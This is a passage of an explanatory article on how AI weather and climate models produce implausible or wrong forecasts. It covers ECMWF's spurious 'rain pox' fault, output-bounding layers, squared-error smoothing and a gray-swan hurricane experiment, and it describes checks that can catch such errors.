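# Catching implausible output from AI weather, climate and scientific prediction models

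## How AI models make predictions, and how the predictions go wrong

An AI weather model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) that learns from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Research groups released the first strong ones around 2023, and several national weather services now run their own every day. Related networks simulate the climate for decades ahead, predict the shapes of proteins and propose new materials for chemists to make. The weather models often match or beat older methods on average, using a small fraction of the computing power. But some of what these networks produce is implausible, meaning that it is impossible or very unlikely given physical law or expert knowledge, and some is wrong even though it looks reasonable. Developers and users therefore rely on guardrails,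 which are limits, checks or rules that stop or flag a bad result before someone acts on it. Weather is a good place to begin because forecasters learn within days whether a prediction came true, and they can compare it with forecasts based on physics.

### From observations to a forecast

Weather services have forecast by computer simulation since the 1960s, following a plan that Vilhelm Bjerknes set out in 1904. The plan is to first determine the current state of the atmosphere, then use the laws of physics to calculate how it will change (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026, *What is a realistic forecast?*).

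Nobody measures the atmosphere everywhere at once, so forecasters first have to estimate its current state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, combines readings from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a short forecast, which fills the gaps between the readings. ECMWF calls the result an analysis and uses it as the starting state for the next forecast (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

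From there, a physics-based model divides the air into grid cells and uses equations of motion, heat and moisture to compute how conditions in every cell will change over a short interval. It repeats this calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. Modellers represent processes smaller than a cell, such as single thunderclouds, with approximate formulas tuned against data, so even this method does not rely on physics alone.

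An AI weather model begins with a starting state, as a physics-based model does, but uses a neural network in place of the equations. Its developers usually train it on ERA5, a reanalysis from ECMWF that reconstructs past global weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model. During training, the network receives the atmosphere at some past moment and estimates its state six hours later. A loss function measures how far the estimate is from ERA5, and the computer adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss slightly. After a few hundred thousand rounds, the network forecasts well. Ben-Bouallègue describes the change as one of logic, because physicists deduce their models' rules from theory, whereas an AI model's rules come from data by induction. People cannot read these rules directly, and the model can predict negative rainfall,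 for instance, unless its developers build in a constraint against it.

*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast that predicts six variables at each of 13 heights, plus five at the surface, on a grid with quarter-degree spacing. That makes about 86 million values for each six-hour step. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as its next input, a procedure called rollout. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps. ECMWF's AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), produces a forecast of that length in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025).

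After the first step of a rollout, the model's input includes its own earlier predictions and their errors. Developers therefore add a second phase of training in which the model forecasts from its own output, up to 72 hours ahead in both GraphCast and AIFS. A ten-day forecast is more than three times that long.

The starting state, or analysis, also affects an AI model's forecast. Early in 2026 ECMWF was about to upgrade its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which also produces the analysis. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes a two-month trial that started several AI models from the new analysis and compared the results with forecasts from the old one. The upgraded IFS made better forecasts. Forecasts from Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet hardly changed, while those from GraphCast, Microsoft's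 Aurora and the then current AIFS got worse. These three models had been fine-tuned (given extra training) to get the best possible forecasts, which also made them more sensitive to the analysis they started from. ECMWF has since fine-tuned AIFS on prototype data from the new system. It is also running a prototype that forecasts from observations alone, without an analysis.

A single forecast, by either method, does not show how uncertain it is. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states or model versions. The differences among the members, called the spread, indicate how far to trust any one of them. AI models can also produce members by feeding random noise into the network. In a good ensemble, the spread matches the error of the ensemble mean on average. This is not always true of AI ensembles, and ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting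 issues* lists too large a spread for a range of variables. A more serious limitation of an ensemble as a guardrail is that members sharing a network can share a flaw, so they can agree closely and all be wrong.

### The models and the centres that run them

Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet drew wide attention in 2023, when they matched or surpassed ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on standard scores up to ten days ahead. ECMWF ran all three, and later Aurora, as experiments alongside its own system. It stopped in May 2026, partly because of the trial just described and partly because weather services now had their own AI models to offer.

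ECMWF put the single-forecast version of AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025 and AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts, on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). Second versions of both followed on 12 May 2026. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three systems on 17 December 2025. One of them, the AI model AIGFS, uses up to 99.7 per cent less computing than its physics-based counterpart, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The others are an AI ensemble, AIGEFS, and a "grand ensemble" that combines AIGEFS with NOAA's physics-based ensemble. In initial tests, the grand ensemble performed better than either of the ensembles it combines, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). This suggests that the AI and physics-based methods make partly different mistakes.

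The German, Canadian and British weather services have kept their physics-based models as they adopt or test AI models. Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), started its AI model AICON on 2 March 2026. DWD's *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026) presents AICON as an addition to ICON, the physics-based model central to its forecasting. In May, Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced a hybrid system in which an AI model called GEML steers the large-scale pattern while a physics-based model computes the finer detail. According to the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting*, physics-based models still underpin its forecasts and severe weather warnings, and its scientists are assessing Google's WeatherNext 3 in experimental settings only.

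### Why squared error makes a forecast smooth

Most of the first AI weather models learned by minimising mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome across all grid points. This is a natural choice, but it has an awkward side effect. Suppose a storm drops 10 mm of rain on the eastern of two neighbouring grid cells and none on the western one.

| Forecast | West cell (mm) | East cell (mm) | Sum of squared errors |
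|---|---|---|---|
| Storm in the wrong cell | 10 | 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| No storm at all | 0 | 0 | 0 + 100 = 100 |
| Weak blur over both cells | 5 | 5 | 25 + 25 = 50 |

The first forecast gets the storm's strength exactly right but places it one cell away from where it occurred. Anyone deciding whether to expect heavy rain in the area would want that forecast, but it gets the worst score. Squared error counts the mistake twice, once in the cell where the forecast missed the storm and once in the cell where it wrongly placed it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The blurred forecast scores much better, even though it shows 5 mm in both cells and neither cell received that amount.

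If the storm is equally likely to hit either cell, a forecast that picks one has a squared error of 0 half the time and 200 the other half, an average of 100. A blurred forecast that splits the storm between them has a squared error of 50 every time, so a network trained to minimise squared error will learn to blur.

Subich and colleagues prove the general case in a few lines. Let the true weather vary around its mean with a standard deviation of 1, let the forecast vary with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The expected squared error is then

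σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

and it is smallest when σ = ρ. A perfectly predictable quantity (ρ = 1) keeps its full variability. At a correlation of 0.5 the best-scoring forecast has only half the variability of real weather, with an error of 0.75. A forecast with realistic variability scores 1, no better than predicting the average every day.

Squared error penalises displacement most heavily in small features, because the same displacement is a larger part of their width. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather prediction, compares a 50 km position error in a thunderstorm system with the same error in one of the planet-wide waves that steer the weather. By its approximation, the penalty for the thunderstorm system is 1,600 times as large, though the exact formula gives closer to 1,300. Small features are also harder to predict, increasingly so with each day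 ahead, so a model that minimises squared error keeps the broad pattern and flattens the detail.

GraphCast's grid points are roughly 28 km apart, but Subich and colleagues put its effective resolution, the smallest scale at which it reproduces weather with realistic strength, at 1,250 km. Its forecast of the February 2022 winter storm Eunice, made three and a half days ahead, was too weak and too smooth. The researchers then briefly retrained GraphCast with a loss function that scored the strength of features separately from their position. This improved the effective resolution to 160 km, along with forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds.

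A sharp forecast can still show a convincing storm in the wrong place, because the new loss function cannot make an unpredictable storm predictable. Other developers have turned to ensembles. AIFS ENS was trained with a probabilistic score that evaluates the whole set of forecasts, and ECMWF reports much better fine detail than in the single-forecast version. Canada's hybrid avoids losing fine detail by leaving the small scales to a physics-based model.

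### Four kinds of failure

Smoothing is a bias that runs through a whole forecast. More local faults turn up as well, and together they fall into four groups.

- An impossible value lies outside what physics allows, such as the negative rainfall that Moldovan and colleagues found in an early version of AIFS.
- Contradictory variables may each be possible alone but cannot occur together, as in the cases of rain without cloud in ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*.
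- Drift or breakdown sets in over a long rollout, as when AIFS ENS develops unphysical patches of temperature and pressure under high ground, mostly after day ten.
- A plausible but wrong value breaks no rule and fits its surroundings, yet the weather turns out otherwise.

A computer can catch many impossible or contradictory values without knowing what the weather will do, by applying simple rules such as that rainfall is never below zero and that rain needs cloud. Breakdown often shows on a map, and developers can look for it by running the model longer than any forecast requires. Plausible but wrong values are harder to catch. If a model forecasts winds of 25 metres per second for a storm that will blow at 35, the forecast speed is within the normal range, the pressure field around it may look right, and there is no evidence of the error until the storm arrives.

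Physics-based models make ordinary forecast errors of this sort every day. AI models also produce what Ben-Bouallègue calls hallucinations, features that are statistically plausible but obviously wrong to someone who understands the weather in question. Scores usually don't reveal them, so catching them depends on someone with that knowledge carefully reading the individual forecasts in which they appear.

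A forecast can also be accurate in one respect and wrong in another. A study that Ben-Bouallègue cites found that AI models captured storm Ciarán's track well but generally underestimated its strongest winds, and that some represented its intensification poorly. Checking only the storm's position would have missed these errors.

### Scoring afterwards and checking beforehand

In meteorology, verification means scoring forecasts against what happened, usually over months of cases, so it can begin only after the weather has occurred. Human review happens earlier, when a qualified person examines a result before anyone publishes it or acts on it. The two are easy to confuse because "verify" in everyday English means to check something before relying on it, and because meteorologists sometimes call an expert's reading of individual forecasts "subjective verification".

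Verification helps a weather service choose which model to prefer in general, but it is poor evidence about today's forecast, partly because it averages errors over many forecasts. Suppose a model misses the temperature by 1 °C on 364 days of the year and by 15 °C on the remaining day. Its root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 1.3 °C. A second model that is off by 1.5 °C every day scores worse, even though its forecast would have been far better on the one day when it mattered. Real records show something like this pattern. KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes AI models that do well in average conditions and less well when heat, cold or wind breaks records.

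The double penalty is a second reason for caution, since a model can raise its score by blurring out storms that people need to know about. A score also depends on the inputs the model had at the time. GraphCast's forecasts over north-eastern Europe and Russia became colder after its input analysis changed, which its record up to 2025 could not have shown.

Human reviewers can catch what an average hides, but they can't check everything. DWD's computer automatically produced about 100 million maps and charts in 2025, or some 270,000 a day. Meteorologists can look closely at only a tiny share of these and have to choose which. DWD's vice-president, Renate Hagedorn, wants AI to take over standard products and says that human advice remains decisive in critical situations. That division of labour depends on someone recognising a critical situation, which is harder when the forecast has smoothed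 a dangerous storm into an ordinary one.

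## Spurious rain in ECMWF's operational AI model

Rain is difficult for a neural network to predict because, unlike temperature, which varies smoothly around an average, it is exactly zero in many places, never negative, and occasionally very large. Test versions of AIFS Single, the ECMWF AI model that makes one forecast at a time, often predicted negative rainfall. ECMWF fixed this with a hard constraint, a limit built into a model so that it cannot output a forbidden value. Version 1.0, which went into operation in February 2025, could not predict negative rainfall, but at certain isolated points it predicted rain day after day under clear skies. The constraint did not prevent this, so ECMWF had to change the model's training to remove the false rain.

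### Less than no rain

*AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) maps one day's rain from a forecast that the last test version started on 1 June 2023. Negative values were common. In many places the model also predicted more convective rain than total rain, which is impossible because convective rain is the part of the total that falls from rising columns of warm, moist air, such as thunderclouds. The network calculated the two amounts independently, and nothing in it kept them consistent.

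Compared with readings from European weather stations in 2023, the test version also predicted falls of less than 1 mm far too often and falls of more than 10 mm too rarely. For the same day in June, GraphCast and the Chinese model FuXi also spread light rain too widely, and GraphCast produced negative rainfall values as well. FuXi's map contained no negative values only because a later step had replaced them with zero.

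ECMWF's developers added a final layer to the network that converts its raw output into permitted values, and trained the network with that layer in place. They could instead have added a penalty to the loss function for every impossible value, but a penalty makes such values rarer without ruling them out.

### A final layer of limits

For total rainfall the layer uses a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit):

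ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

A raw output of 2.5 stays at 2.5, and a raw output of −0.3 becomes 0. Some quantities also need an upper limit. Cloud cover, for example, is a fraction of the sky, so it must lie between 0 and 1. For these quantities the developers use HardTanh, which changes values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged.

HardTanh also solves the problem of the part and the whole. The network no longer predicts an amount of convective rain. It predicts a raw number cp′, which the final layer turns into a share of the total rainfall, tp:

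cp = HardTanh(cp′) × tp.

Suppose the total is 4 mm.

| Raw output cp′ | HardTanh(cp′) | Convective rain cp |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 4 mm |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 mm |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 mm |

The limit keeps the amount of convective rain between zero and the total. Without it, a raw share of 1.3 would have meant 5.2 mm of convective rain out of a total of 4 mm. The developers call this method fraction bounding. According to Moldovan and colleagues, they also use it for snowfall as a share of total precipitation, and for low, medium and high cloud as shares of total cloud cover. They apply ReLU to rain, runoff, humidity and sunlight reaching the ground, and HardTanh to total cloud cover and soil moisture.

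The limits work properly only if a physical value of zero is also zero inside the network. Developers normally rescale each variable before training by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then represents average rainfall, so ReLU would prevent the model from predicting anything drier than average. For variables with a ReLU limit, ECMWF therefore skips the subtraction. It also divides convective rain and snowfall by the standard deviation of total precipitation, so that their shares of the total stay the same when converted back into millimetres.

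These limits were almost certainly part of version 1.0 from its launch. ECMWF's *update readme for 1.1*, a revision of the model's public notes, describes version 1.1 as a slight modification, mainly to remove spurious rain points. The notes for version 1.0 had already listed better rainfall forecasts among its improvements.

Rainfall scores rose by up to 12 per cent, and forecasts gained about a day, so a four-day forecast was roughly as good as a three-day forecast had been. But the new model also had more training data and more variables, either of which might have been responsible. Moldovan and colleagues therefore retrained it with the same data and settings, leaving out only the limit on total rainfall. Over June, July and August 2023, this version did about as well as the old test version. They conclude that the limit accounts for most of the improvement in rainfall forecasts. The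 comparison covers a single season, but it changes only one thing, so it is much better evidence than comparing the old model with the new. The limit does not explain the model's other gains. Upper-air forecasts improved mainly because the developers had added more years of training data.

### Why clipping afterwards is weaker

A simpler and common method, known as clipping, is to replace negative rain with zero after the forecast. ECMWF did this with the test version. Clipping and the limit both remove negative values from the map, but the limit also improves the forecast, a difference that arises during training.

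For a forecast f and a true value o, the squared error is (f − o)². The computer adjusts the network using the gradient of this error, 2(f − o), which is how fast the error changes as the forecast rises. A negative gradient pushes the forecast up and a positive one pushes it down. Moldovan and colleagues give three examples for a network without a limit.

| Situation | Forecast (mm) | Truth (mm) | Gradient | Push |
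|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, forecast below zero | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | Up |
| Light rain, forecast too low | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.4 | Up |
| Almost dry, forecast too high | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.4 | Down |

In the dry case, the network's output correctly indicated no rain, but it receives exactly the same correction as when the network misses some real rain, so the gradient does not distinguish the two cases.

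One might expect the network to settle on a small negative number for "dry" and leave it there. It can't, because the true values near zero lie all on one side. Some are exactly zero, some are slightly above, and none are below. Call their average μ, which must then be greater than zero. For a forecast ε close to zero, the average gradient is

2(ε − μ).

This is negative whenever ε is less than μ, so training raises dry forecasts until they reach μ, a small positive amount of rain. Clipping changes −0.2 mm to zero, but it leaves a false 0.05 mm on the map as drizzle because positive values are permitted.

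When ReLU is part of the training, a raw output of −0.2 becomes 0 before the error is calculated. If the place was dry, the error is 0, so the network can use the whole negative range for dry weather. The researchers removed the final layer from the finished model to see these raw values. Over the Sahara the values were strongly negative, and they rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain. They were also weakly correlated with humidity, at about 0.3.

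In a five-day forecast, the model without the limit predicted zero or negative rain at about 10 per cent of grid points, while the model with the limit predicted zero at about 30 per cent. Light rain, meaning up to 0.5 mm in six hours, covered about 60 per cent of points without the limit and 40 per cent with it. The model without the limit was evidently predicting light rain at points where the other predicted none. These percentages come from one forecast, but the station readings for all of 2023 show the same excess of light rain in the old test version, which also had no limit.

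A drawback of ReLU is that the network gets no direct correction when it misses rain in places where its raw output is negative, because a small change in that output leaves the forecast at zero. Moldovan and colleagues argue that the network still learns about such places from other variables, especially humidity, which share its internal representation of the atmosphere.

The limits also did not make the rainfall accurate. ECMWF still repeatedly sees small amounts, below about 0.1 mm in six hours, over places like the Sahara where they look impossible. Falls of more than 10 mm remain too rare. Convective rain now never exceeds total rain, but in tests from mid-February 2025 it made up 47 per cent of the world's rain in AIFS Single and 56 per cent in the physics-based IFS. Both shares are physically possible, and ECMWF says it is hard to establish which is more accurate.

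### Rain from a clear sky

The final layer has no rule linking rain to cloud. In the months after the launch, AIFS Single began to predict rain at particular grid points when the weather did not favour it, such as under high pressure with no cloud. One of these points is in the Fens in eastern England, and another is in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. At 2 mm a day, it would add 30 mm over a full 15-day forecast.

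The false rain always seemed to occur in the same locations, but its timing varied. Some forecasts had none at a known trouble spot, while others had it for several days at the start, middle or end, or throughout. Where real rain fell, the false rain appeared to add to it. Maps of accumulated rain looked spotty, and the fault became known as "rain pox".

The explanation involves soil moisture, which the developers added as a variable in version 1.0, partly to help forecast drought. Rain wets the ground, so rain and wet soil occur together in the training data. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, explains that the model had learned an unphysical relationship between the two. In effect, it had learned to infer rain from the state of the soil, although the main influence runs from rain to soil.

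This did little visible harm until the soil moisture in the starting state changed. ECMWF introduces a new version of the IFS, called a cycle, every year or two, and a new cycle can alter the analysis from which AIFS starts. Pinnington attributes the outbreak to such a change. The cycle was presumably 49r1, which ECMWF introduced on 12 November 2024, according to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*. The next cycle came in May 2026. The operational analyses used to train AIFS Single ended in 2022, so they included no soil moisture from the new cycle.

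ECMWF corrected the soil moisture in the starting state, which was the trigger, and retrained the model to fix the underlying weakness. The loss function multiplies each variable's squared error by a weight and adds up the results. The weight for soil moisture had been too high, so training strongly pushed the network to organize what it learned around that variable. The developers cut that weight by a factor of 100 and changed almost nothing else, and the false points disappeared.

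Retraining was a more lasting fix than correcting the starting state alone. That correction might have removed the spurious rain from the maps, but the model would still have contained the false relationship, and another change in soil moisture could have brought the rain back.

ECMWF (2025) separately told users about a soil-moisture problem in its physics-based forecasts, for which it had made an emergency fix on 14 May 2025. This may be the starting-state fault that Pinnington describes, although the notice concerns only the IFS.

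The retrained model, version 1.1, went live on 31 July 2025 with the 06:00 UTC forecast run, according to ECMWF's notice to users (ECMWF, 2025). Moldovan and colleagues give 27 August instead. The July date is more likely to be right for the operational switch, because the notice identifies the exact run and ECMWF's list of known issues also gives July.

Neither ECMWF, in its notice to users and list of known issues, nor Pinnington, in his slides, says who first spotted the false rain. The description of the fault mentions two places by name and the pattern of accumulated rain, which suggests that somebody was looking at maps. That person may have worked for ECMWF or been one of the many outside users of its forecasts.

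### Checks that could have caught the false rain

A limit on the range of values could not have separated the false rain from real rain, because 2 mm in a day is ordinary in eastern England and even 25 mm is possible. Raising the lower limit or adding an upper one would have removed real rain elsewhere and left most of the false rain in place.

Rain pox barely changes a model's average scores. Each map from AIFS Single has more than 500,000 grid points. If 100 of them each received 2 mm of false rain on the same day, the map's average would rise by about 0.0004 mm. A score based on rain gauges would not reflect the false rain unless a gauge stood near one of the affected points. ECMWF found no significant change in skill between versions 1.0 and 1.1, though Pinnington mentions small improvements.

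The test period also made the fault harder to find. Moldovan and colleagues scored forecasts for 2023, before the new IFS cycle. If the change in soil moisture triggered the fault, tests on that year could not have revealed its full extent. The researchers also examined two storms from early 2025, after the cycle had changed, but they mapped only the regions that the storms hit. A worldwide trial with recent starting states would have been more likely to reveal the fault.

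Repetition at one place was a much better clue. A program could compare the rain at each grid point with the rain at its neighbours every day for a month, and count how often the point stood out. Real isolated showers fall in different places from day to day, so a point that gets 2 mm more than everything around it on 20 days out of 30 needs an explanation. Mountains and islands can be persistently wetter than their surroundings, so a meteorologist would have to compare the flagged points with the terrain and with past rainfall. This would be quick in the Fens, which have no mountains. The program would need many forecasts, because some runs showed no false rain even at the known points.

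The other clue was rain without cloud. AIFS Single has predicted cloud cover since version 1.0, so a program could compare the two within a single forecast, before publication and without outside data. AIFS predicts completely clear and completely overcast skies too rarely, another effect of training on squared error, so a rule that required exactly zero cloud would miss many cases. A rule that flagged more than 1 mm of rain under, say, less than 10 per cent cloud would be more useful. It would also exclude the faint drizzle over the Sahara, which would otherwise trigger too many alarms.

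The cloud rule would miss false rain added to real rain, because there would be plenty of cloud. The repetition check might still find it, but less easily, because rain varies from point to point within a real weather system. ECMWF is less certain about these cases than about those under clear skies. If both checks flagged a point in dry weather, though, that would be a reason to distrust the model's rain at the same point in wet weather.

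Neither check would have revealed the cause. To find it, developers could run the same forecast twice, changing only the soil moisture at one point, and see whether rain appeared there. This kind of test works best when they already suspect a particular variable, which is why the strange maps were valuable.

### ECMWF's public lists of known issues

ECMWF publishes a list of known forecasting issues for each of its main systems: the IFS, AIFS Single and the ensemble AIFS ENS. Each entry describes a fault and any work ECMWF has reported on it. New entries are green. Entries for fixed faults turn grey but stay on the page because people still use old forecasts. For example, someone studying AIFS rainfall from spring 2025 needs to know about the false rain in the Fens.

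The best entries are specific enough to act on. According to one, AIFS Single generally predicts sunlight at the ground better than the IFS does, but its errors are larger and rather persistent around the Horn of Africa. A solar power planner in Ethiopia could therefore use the IFS there and AIFS elsewhere.

The list for AIFS ENS includes false patches that develop under high ground, particularly after day ten. ECMWF's example is an artefact in the 1,000-hectopascal temperature over the Andes at 360 hours, the last step of a 15-day forecast. Air normally reaches that pressure close to sea level, which in the Andes is inside the mountains. The model's temperature there doesn't describe real air, so no observation can show that it is wrong. A person can spot the artefact on a map, and a program could find it by searching for patches shaped like a mountain range. The artefacts also affect maps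 of sea-level pressure, which forecasters use all the time.

A list of known issues helps only the people who read it. It doesn't mark bad grid points in a given day's forecast, and a company whose software downloads the forecasts automatically may never open the page. ECMWF and its distributors are aware of this. WeatherBELL's *ECMWF AIFS Ensemble v1 Release and More* (2025), a notice to the private weather company's customers, includes a request to read about the known issues before using the data in operations.

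The lists also lag behind events, since somebody has to notice a fault, confirm it and write it down. ECMWF made its emergency correction to soil moisture in May 2025 and later apologised for not telling users sooner. To learn of faults sooner, ECMWF asks users to report problems through its support portal. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) describes how a user in one of its member states reported forecasts of too much rain in 2025. The investigation helped lead ECMWF to add a measure of how dry the air is to its statistical correction of IFS rainfall.

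### What changed in May 2026

ECMWF replaced both AIFS models on the day it upgraded the IFS to Cycle 50r1. In trials, the old AIFS had performed worse with the new cycle's analysis. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in temperature near the ground rose by as much as 20 per cent. The rain pox had appeared when an earlier cycle changed the starting state and the AI model was left unchanged. This time the developers fine-tuned AIFS before the switch.

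The available data from the new cycle covered mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024, so they included little of the northern winter. Extra training reduced the model's dependence on the old analysis but did not remove it. Clare and colleagues report that a small loss of accuracy remains for Arctic temperatures and expect it to shrink as more data become available. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports an increase in error of up to 30 per cent in the Arctic, where the new cycle represents snow on sea ice differently.

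AIFS ENS now has the same limits in its final layer as AIFS Single. Its first version often produced tiny amounts of rain in deserts, below 0.1 mm in six hours. These amounts are negligible on one map but can add up to nearly 4 mm over ten days. Clare and colleagues report that the limits reduce this false rain. The limits do not apply to temperature or pressure, so they cannot be expected to remove the patches under the Andes.

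According to ECMWF's account of the upgrade, the ensemble also gained two variables that AIFS Single already had, convective rain and soil moisture. Soil moisture is the variable behind the rain pox, so it would be sensible to check the ensemble for rain that keeps returning to the same points. Both models now also predict ocean waves and snow cover. These additions are useful, but with each one the network could learn another relationship that holds in the training data and fails later.

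Convective rain has become harder to interpret because, in Cycle 50r1, the IFS transfers some of its convective rain and snow, normally 40 per cent, to the part of the model that handles large-scale weather. ECMWF notes that this changes the meaning of "convective precipitation". AIFS version 2 was trained on older data as well as data from the new cycle, so its training examples probably follow two definitions. Fraction bounding keeps the convective share between zero and the total under either definition.

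The upgrade also corrected a fault unrelated to rain, in the model's Hadley circulation. In this circulation, air rises near the equator, moves towards the poles at high altitude and sinks in the subtropics. AIFS Single 1.1 did not reproduce it properly, and its vertical winds were too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Version 2 forms the circulation correctly and at the expected strength. The improvement did not directly raise the model's forecast scores, but it became apparent when the developers plotted the rising and sinking air.

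## A weather model trained without strong hurricanes

A hurricane forecast that is far too weak is harder to spot on a map than rain from a clear sky, because it looks like a normal forecast of a weaker hurricane. This error is a particular worry for storms stronger than any in a model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong hurricanes from FourCastNet's training data and retraining the model from scratch. They then ran it on 20 of the strongest storms of recent years. The model greatly underestimated the storms' strength, although its average scores were about as good as before.

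Meteorologists call an extreme event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. For AI models, Sun and colleagues use the term for events that are rarer and stronger than anything in the training data, and therefore out of distribution. Nobody can score a forecast of a storm that has never happened, so the researchers turned real storms into gray swans by deleting similar ones from the training data. The same physics governs weak and strong hurricanes, so a model that had learned how wind and pressure interact in weak ones might also forecast strong ones.

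### Five training sets

"Hurricane" and "typhoon" are regional names for a tropical cyclone, which forecasters rank from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. The pressure at the centre falls as a storm strengthens, so the researchers measured strength by sea-level pressure, in hectopascals (hPa). They prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. Each sample is the state of the global atmosphere at one moment.

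| Training set | Samples removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong storms | All with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about a quarter of the data |
| Random | A random quarter of the data, but none with strong storms |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | All with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic storms | All with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

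The 988 hPa limit removes roughly the Category 3 to 5 storms. The random set shows whether less data alone makes the forecasts worse.

The researchers trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights, for a total of 25 models. Training each one took about a week on four graphics processors. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues write in SIAM News that such controlled experiments are uncommon because they require so much computing.

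The 20 test storms, from 2018 to 2023, all stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. The researchers call them Category 5, but the set misses some real Category 5 storms from those years because ERA5 shows many of them with higher pressures than they really had. According to the paper's *Supporting Information* (2025), one of the 20 never happened, and the physics-based model behind ERA5 produced it by mistake. It can still serve as a test case because the researchers compare every forecast with ERA5.

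For each storm they ran all five networks in a group from 51 slightly different starting states, which made 255 forecasts.

### How the forecasts went wrong

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours, and in ERA5 its central pressure fell to about 960 hPa. The full and random models forecast this strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all their forecasts went below 970 hPa. When FourCastNet was trained without strong storms, all 255 of its forecasts showed Lee weakening at first and then recovering very slowly, and none went below 980 hPa in five days.

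The results for all 20 storms were similar. When the forecast started a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the model trained without strong storms had some skill for the first day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. When the forecast started a day after the storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the model predicted weakening. Its predictions seemed to drift back towards the strengths found in its training data.

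A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because they were breaking down numerically, and they eventually blew up. Anyone estimating the risk by counting ensemble members would have mistaken these for a small chance of a Category 5 storm. It is therefore worth checking how an extreme value in an ensemble arose by tracing it back through the forecast.

The random model did about as well as the full one, so the loss of a quarter of the data can't explain the failure. Both still made the strongest storms somewhat too weak, a common bias in AI weather models.

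The training data still included very low pressures, because the researchers had left in storms from the middle latitudes, where pressure often falls below 988 hPa. But these storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. In the tropics, very low pressure goes with violent wind near the centre, whereas in the middle latitudes it often occurs with light wind. The examples of middle-latitude storms did not help the model forecast tropical cyclones. They would also make a simple check against the worldwide range of pressures in the training data ineffective, because 970 hPa would be within that range.

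### A false negative without warning

A false negative is a failure to warn of a real danger. Here, according to the paper, the model forecast a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming. (The SIAM News article puts 980 hPa in the Category 2 range, but the paper's description fits better because the median for Category 3 storms in ERA5 is 987 hPa.) People would still have expected a hurricane, but they might have prepared for much less damage.

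The model's record would not have revealed the problem. Sun and colleagues found that models trained with and without strong storms scored about the same on global weather, tropical weather and storms of Categories 1 and 2. They also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about equally well. Winds over a large area steer a tropical cyclone, and those winds are not rare even for a Category 5 storm. A forecaster who saw the model predict a storm's position correctly day after day could easily come to trust its strength forecast too.

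A model that usually predicts storm paths well can still fail on rare ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted storm paths better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

The ensemble didn't help either. Its members had different starting states and random initial weights, but all five networks had learned from data with the same gap, so they made the same mistake and their forecasts agreed. The researchers had also scaled the differences between starting states down to a tenth of those in ECMWF's data, which probably made the forecasts more alike. Larger differences might have spread the forecasts out, but they would not have given any network an example of a strong tropical storm.

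A detector for unfamiliar input might have flagged the forecasts that began with a storm already below 988 hPa. Forecasters could also have noticed within hours that the real storm was strengthening while the predicted one weakened. The forecasts that began a day earlier are more troubling because a detector would have had little to flag. They started from a storm of familiar strength and ended with one only slightly stronger than those in the training data.

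### Do the wind and pressure match?

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the wind in each forecast matched the pressure. In a tropical cyclone, low pressure at the centre pulls the circling air inward. The centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, an effect of the Earth's rotation, push it outward. Above the layer of air near the surface, where friction matters, these forces nearly cancel. Meteorologists call this gradient-wind balance:

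g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

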